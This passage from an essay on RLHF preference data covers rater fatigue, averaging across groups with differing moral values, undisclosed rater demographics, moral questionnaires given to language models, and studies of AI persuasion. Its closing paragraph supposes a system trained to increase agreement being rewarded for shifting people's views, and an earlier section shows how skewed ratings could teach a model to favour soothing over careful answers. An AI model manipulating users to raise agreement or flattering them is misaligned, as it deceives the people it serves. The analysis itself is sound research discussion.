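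Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that systems should follow agreed norms rather than individual preferences. A hospital might hold a public consultation to decide whether children count, and its software would then apply the result. The man's tiredness would have no effect, and his change of mind would matter only if he persuaded others. That seems right for kidneys, where one rater's second thoughts shouldn't decide who gets a transplant. It is less suitable for a personal assistant, whose user may reasonably want it to respect a change that nobody else has made.

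Tiredness does more damage when many raters share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push raters' choices in the same direction. Suppose rested raters prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 60 percent of the time, and strained raters do so 30 percent of the time. If half the ratings come from strained people, the careful answer wins only 45 percent of comparisons, and the model learns to favor the soothing one. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't correct this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests for this bias but have no results yet. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

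### Averaging over people who disagree

Even if everyone's values stayed the same, a model trained on several groups at once might suit none of them. Suppose a chatbot user asks what to do about a brother who has stolen from his employer. Three equally large groups of raters, who care most about care, loyalty and authority respectively, score four possible answers out of 10:

| Answer | Care group | Loyalty group | Authority group | Average |
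|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help whoever the theft has hurt | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Stand by your brother | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Report the theft | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4.3 |
| There are many sides to this | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The vague answer has the highest average score, although no group ranks it first. This may be acceptable if everyone has to share one answer, since each group prefers it to the other groups' favourites. But if the chatbot can answer each user differently, it could give each group its own favourite, which that group scores three points higher.

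Pairwise comparisons can produce a worse result. Suppose every group gives the vague answer only 4 points. Its average score is now the lowest of the four answers, but two of the three groups still prefer it to any given alternative. If raters always choose the answer they score higher, the vague answer wins two thirds of its comparisons, and a standard reward model ranks it first. This happens because each comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

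The result also depends on who rates the answers. If the care group supplied 60 percent of the raters, its favourite would beat every other answer in most comparisons, and the model would learn that group's favourite as if it were everyone's.

Raters who share the same values can still disagree because they interpret a term differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, and training a separate model for each group would be the wrong remedy.

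### Who supplies the ratings

Outsiders know little about the people whose preferences train the leading chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models. It lists as open questions who these workers are, whether they are a diverse group, and whether labelling the same kind of data repeatedly changes their own preferences.

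*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, quotes Google's first Gemini report, which says the company considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". The survey finds it unclear whether these initiatives include collecting people's preferences.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that in two widely used public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, GPT-4 chose between answers in place of human raters. A model trained on such data learns from people only indirectly, through what GPT-4 had already learned from them.

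Santy and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that language datasets and models match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of others. If chatbot raters are also disproportionately young, chatbots might present younger adults' views as the general view, including their tendency to put less weight on loyalty and authority. Nobody outside the companies can check this without data on the raters' ages and moral profiles.

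### The moral profiles of language models

Researchers have tried to infer a model's values by giving it the questionnaires they give to people. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) had four models answer the MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times in each. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also used the MFQ-2, to compare how models represent different cultures. It lists liberty among the six foundations, but the MFQ-2 has no liberty scale.

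A hundred repetitions give a precise average for one model in one language, but evidence from the original MFQ suggests that the average often doesn't hold in other conditions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models appear to have different moral profiles in different languages. In Chinese, scores were fairly high on all five foundations, while in Hindi purity stood out. The paper treats these scores as a supplement to its tests of how models decide, not as direct evidence of what they value.

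Instructions to play a character also change the scores. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised models' average scores for authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most foundations. The paper picked these three because their effects were large, so a typical persona may change the scores less, but the results show that a model can produce several quite different profiles.

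One set of MFQ-2 scores therefore doesn't show a model's settled values or the values of its raters. Models also learn from huge amounts of text before anyone rates their answers, and the questionnaire can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of the ratings.

### Whether AI changes opinions, behaviour or values

The problem of influence that Carroll and colleagues describe matters more because AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows this in four experiments, in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

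Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points compared with a neutral chat, but only 1.9 points remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but the pattern resembles what panel studies find, where people's attitudes shift temporarily and then return to a baseline.

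The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

So the experiments concern opinions and behaviour, not values. The AI systems also seem to have persuaded people mostly by changing their beliefs about the facts, since conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Someone who learns what a pound can buy for a child may give more without caring more about children. Other evidence that Tomašev and colleagues cite has the same limitation. In one study, short conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent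 on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, but those are beliefs about what happened, not values.

No study seems to have measured people's basic values or moral foundations before and after months of using an AI assistant. Single conversations are a poor guide to the effects of long-term use, because people may talk to an assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeating conversations makes their effects last or add up.

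Even temporary influence can distort what a system learns. If a company asked people for their views right after a conversation like those in the experiments, its data would include the full 12.9-point shift, most of which would later disappear. A system trained to increase agreement would be rewarded for the whole shift. Asking again months later would remove most of that reward, but the system would still be rewarded for lasting changes that people never wanted.
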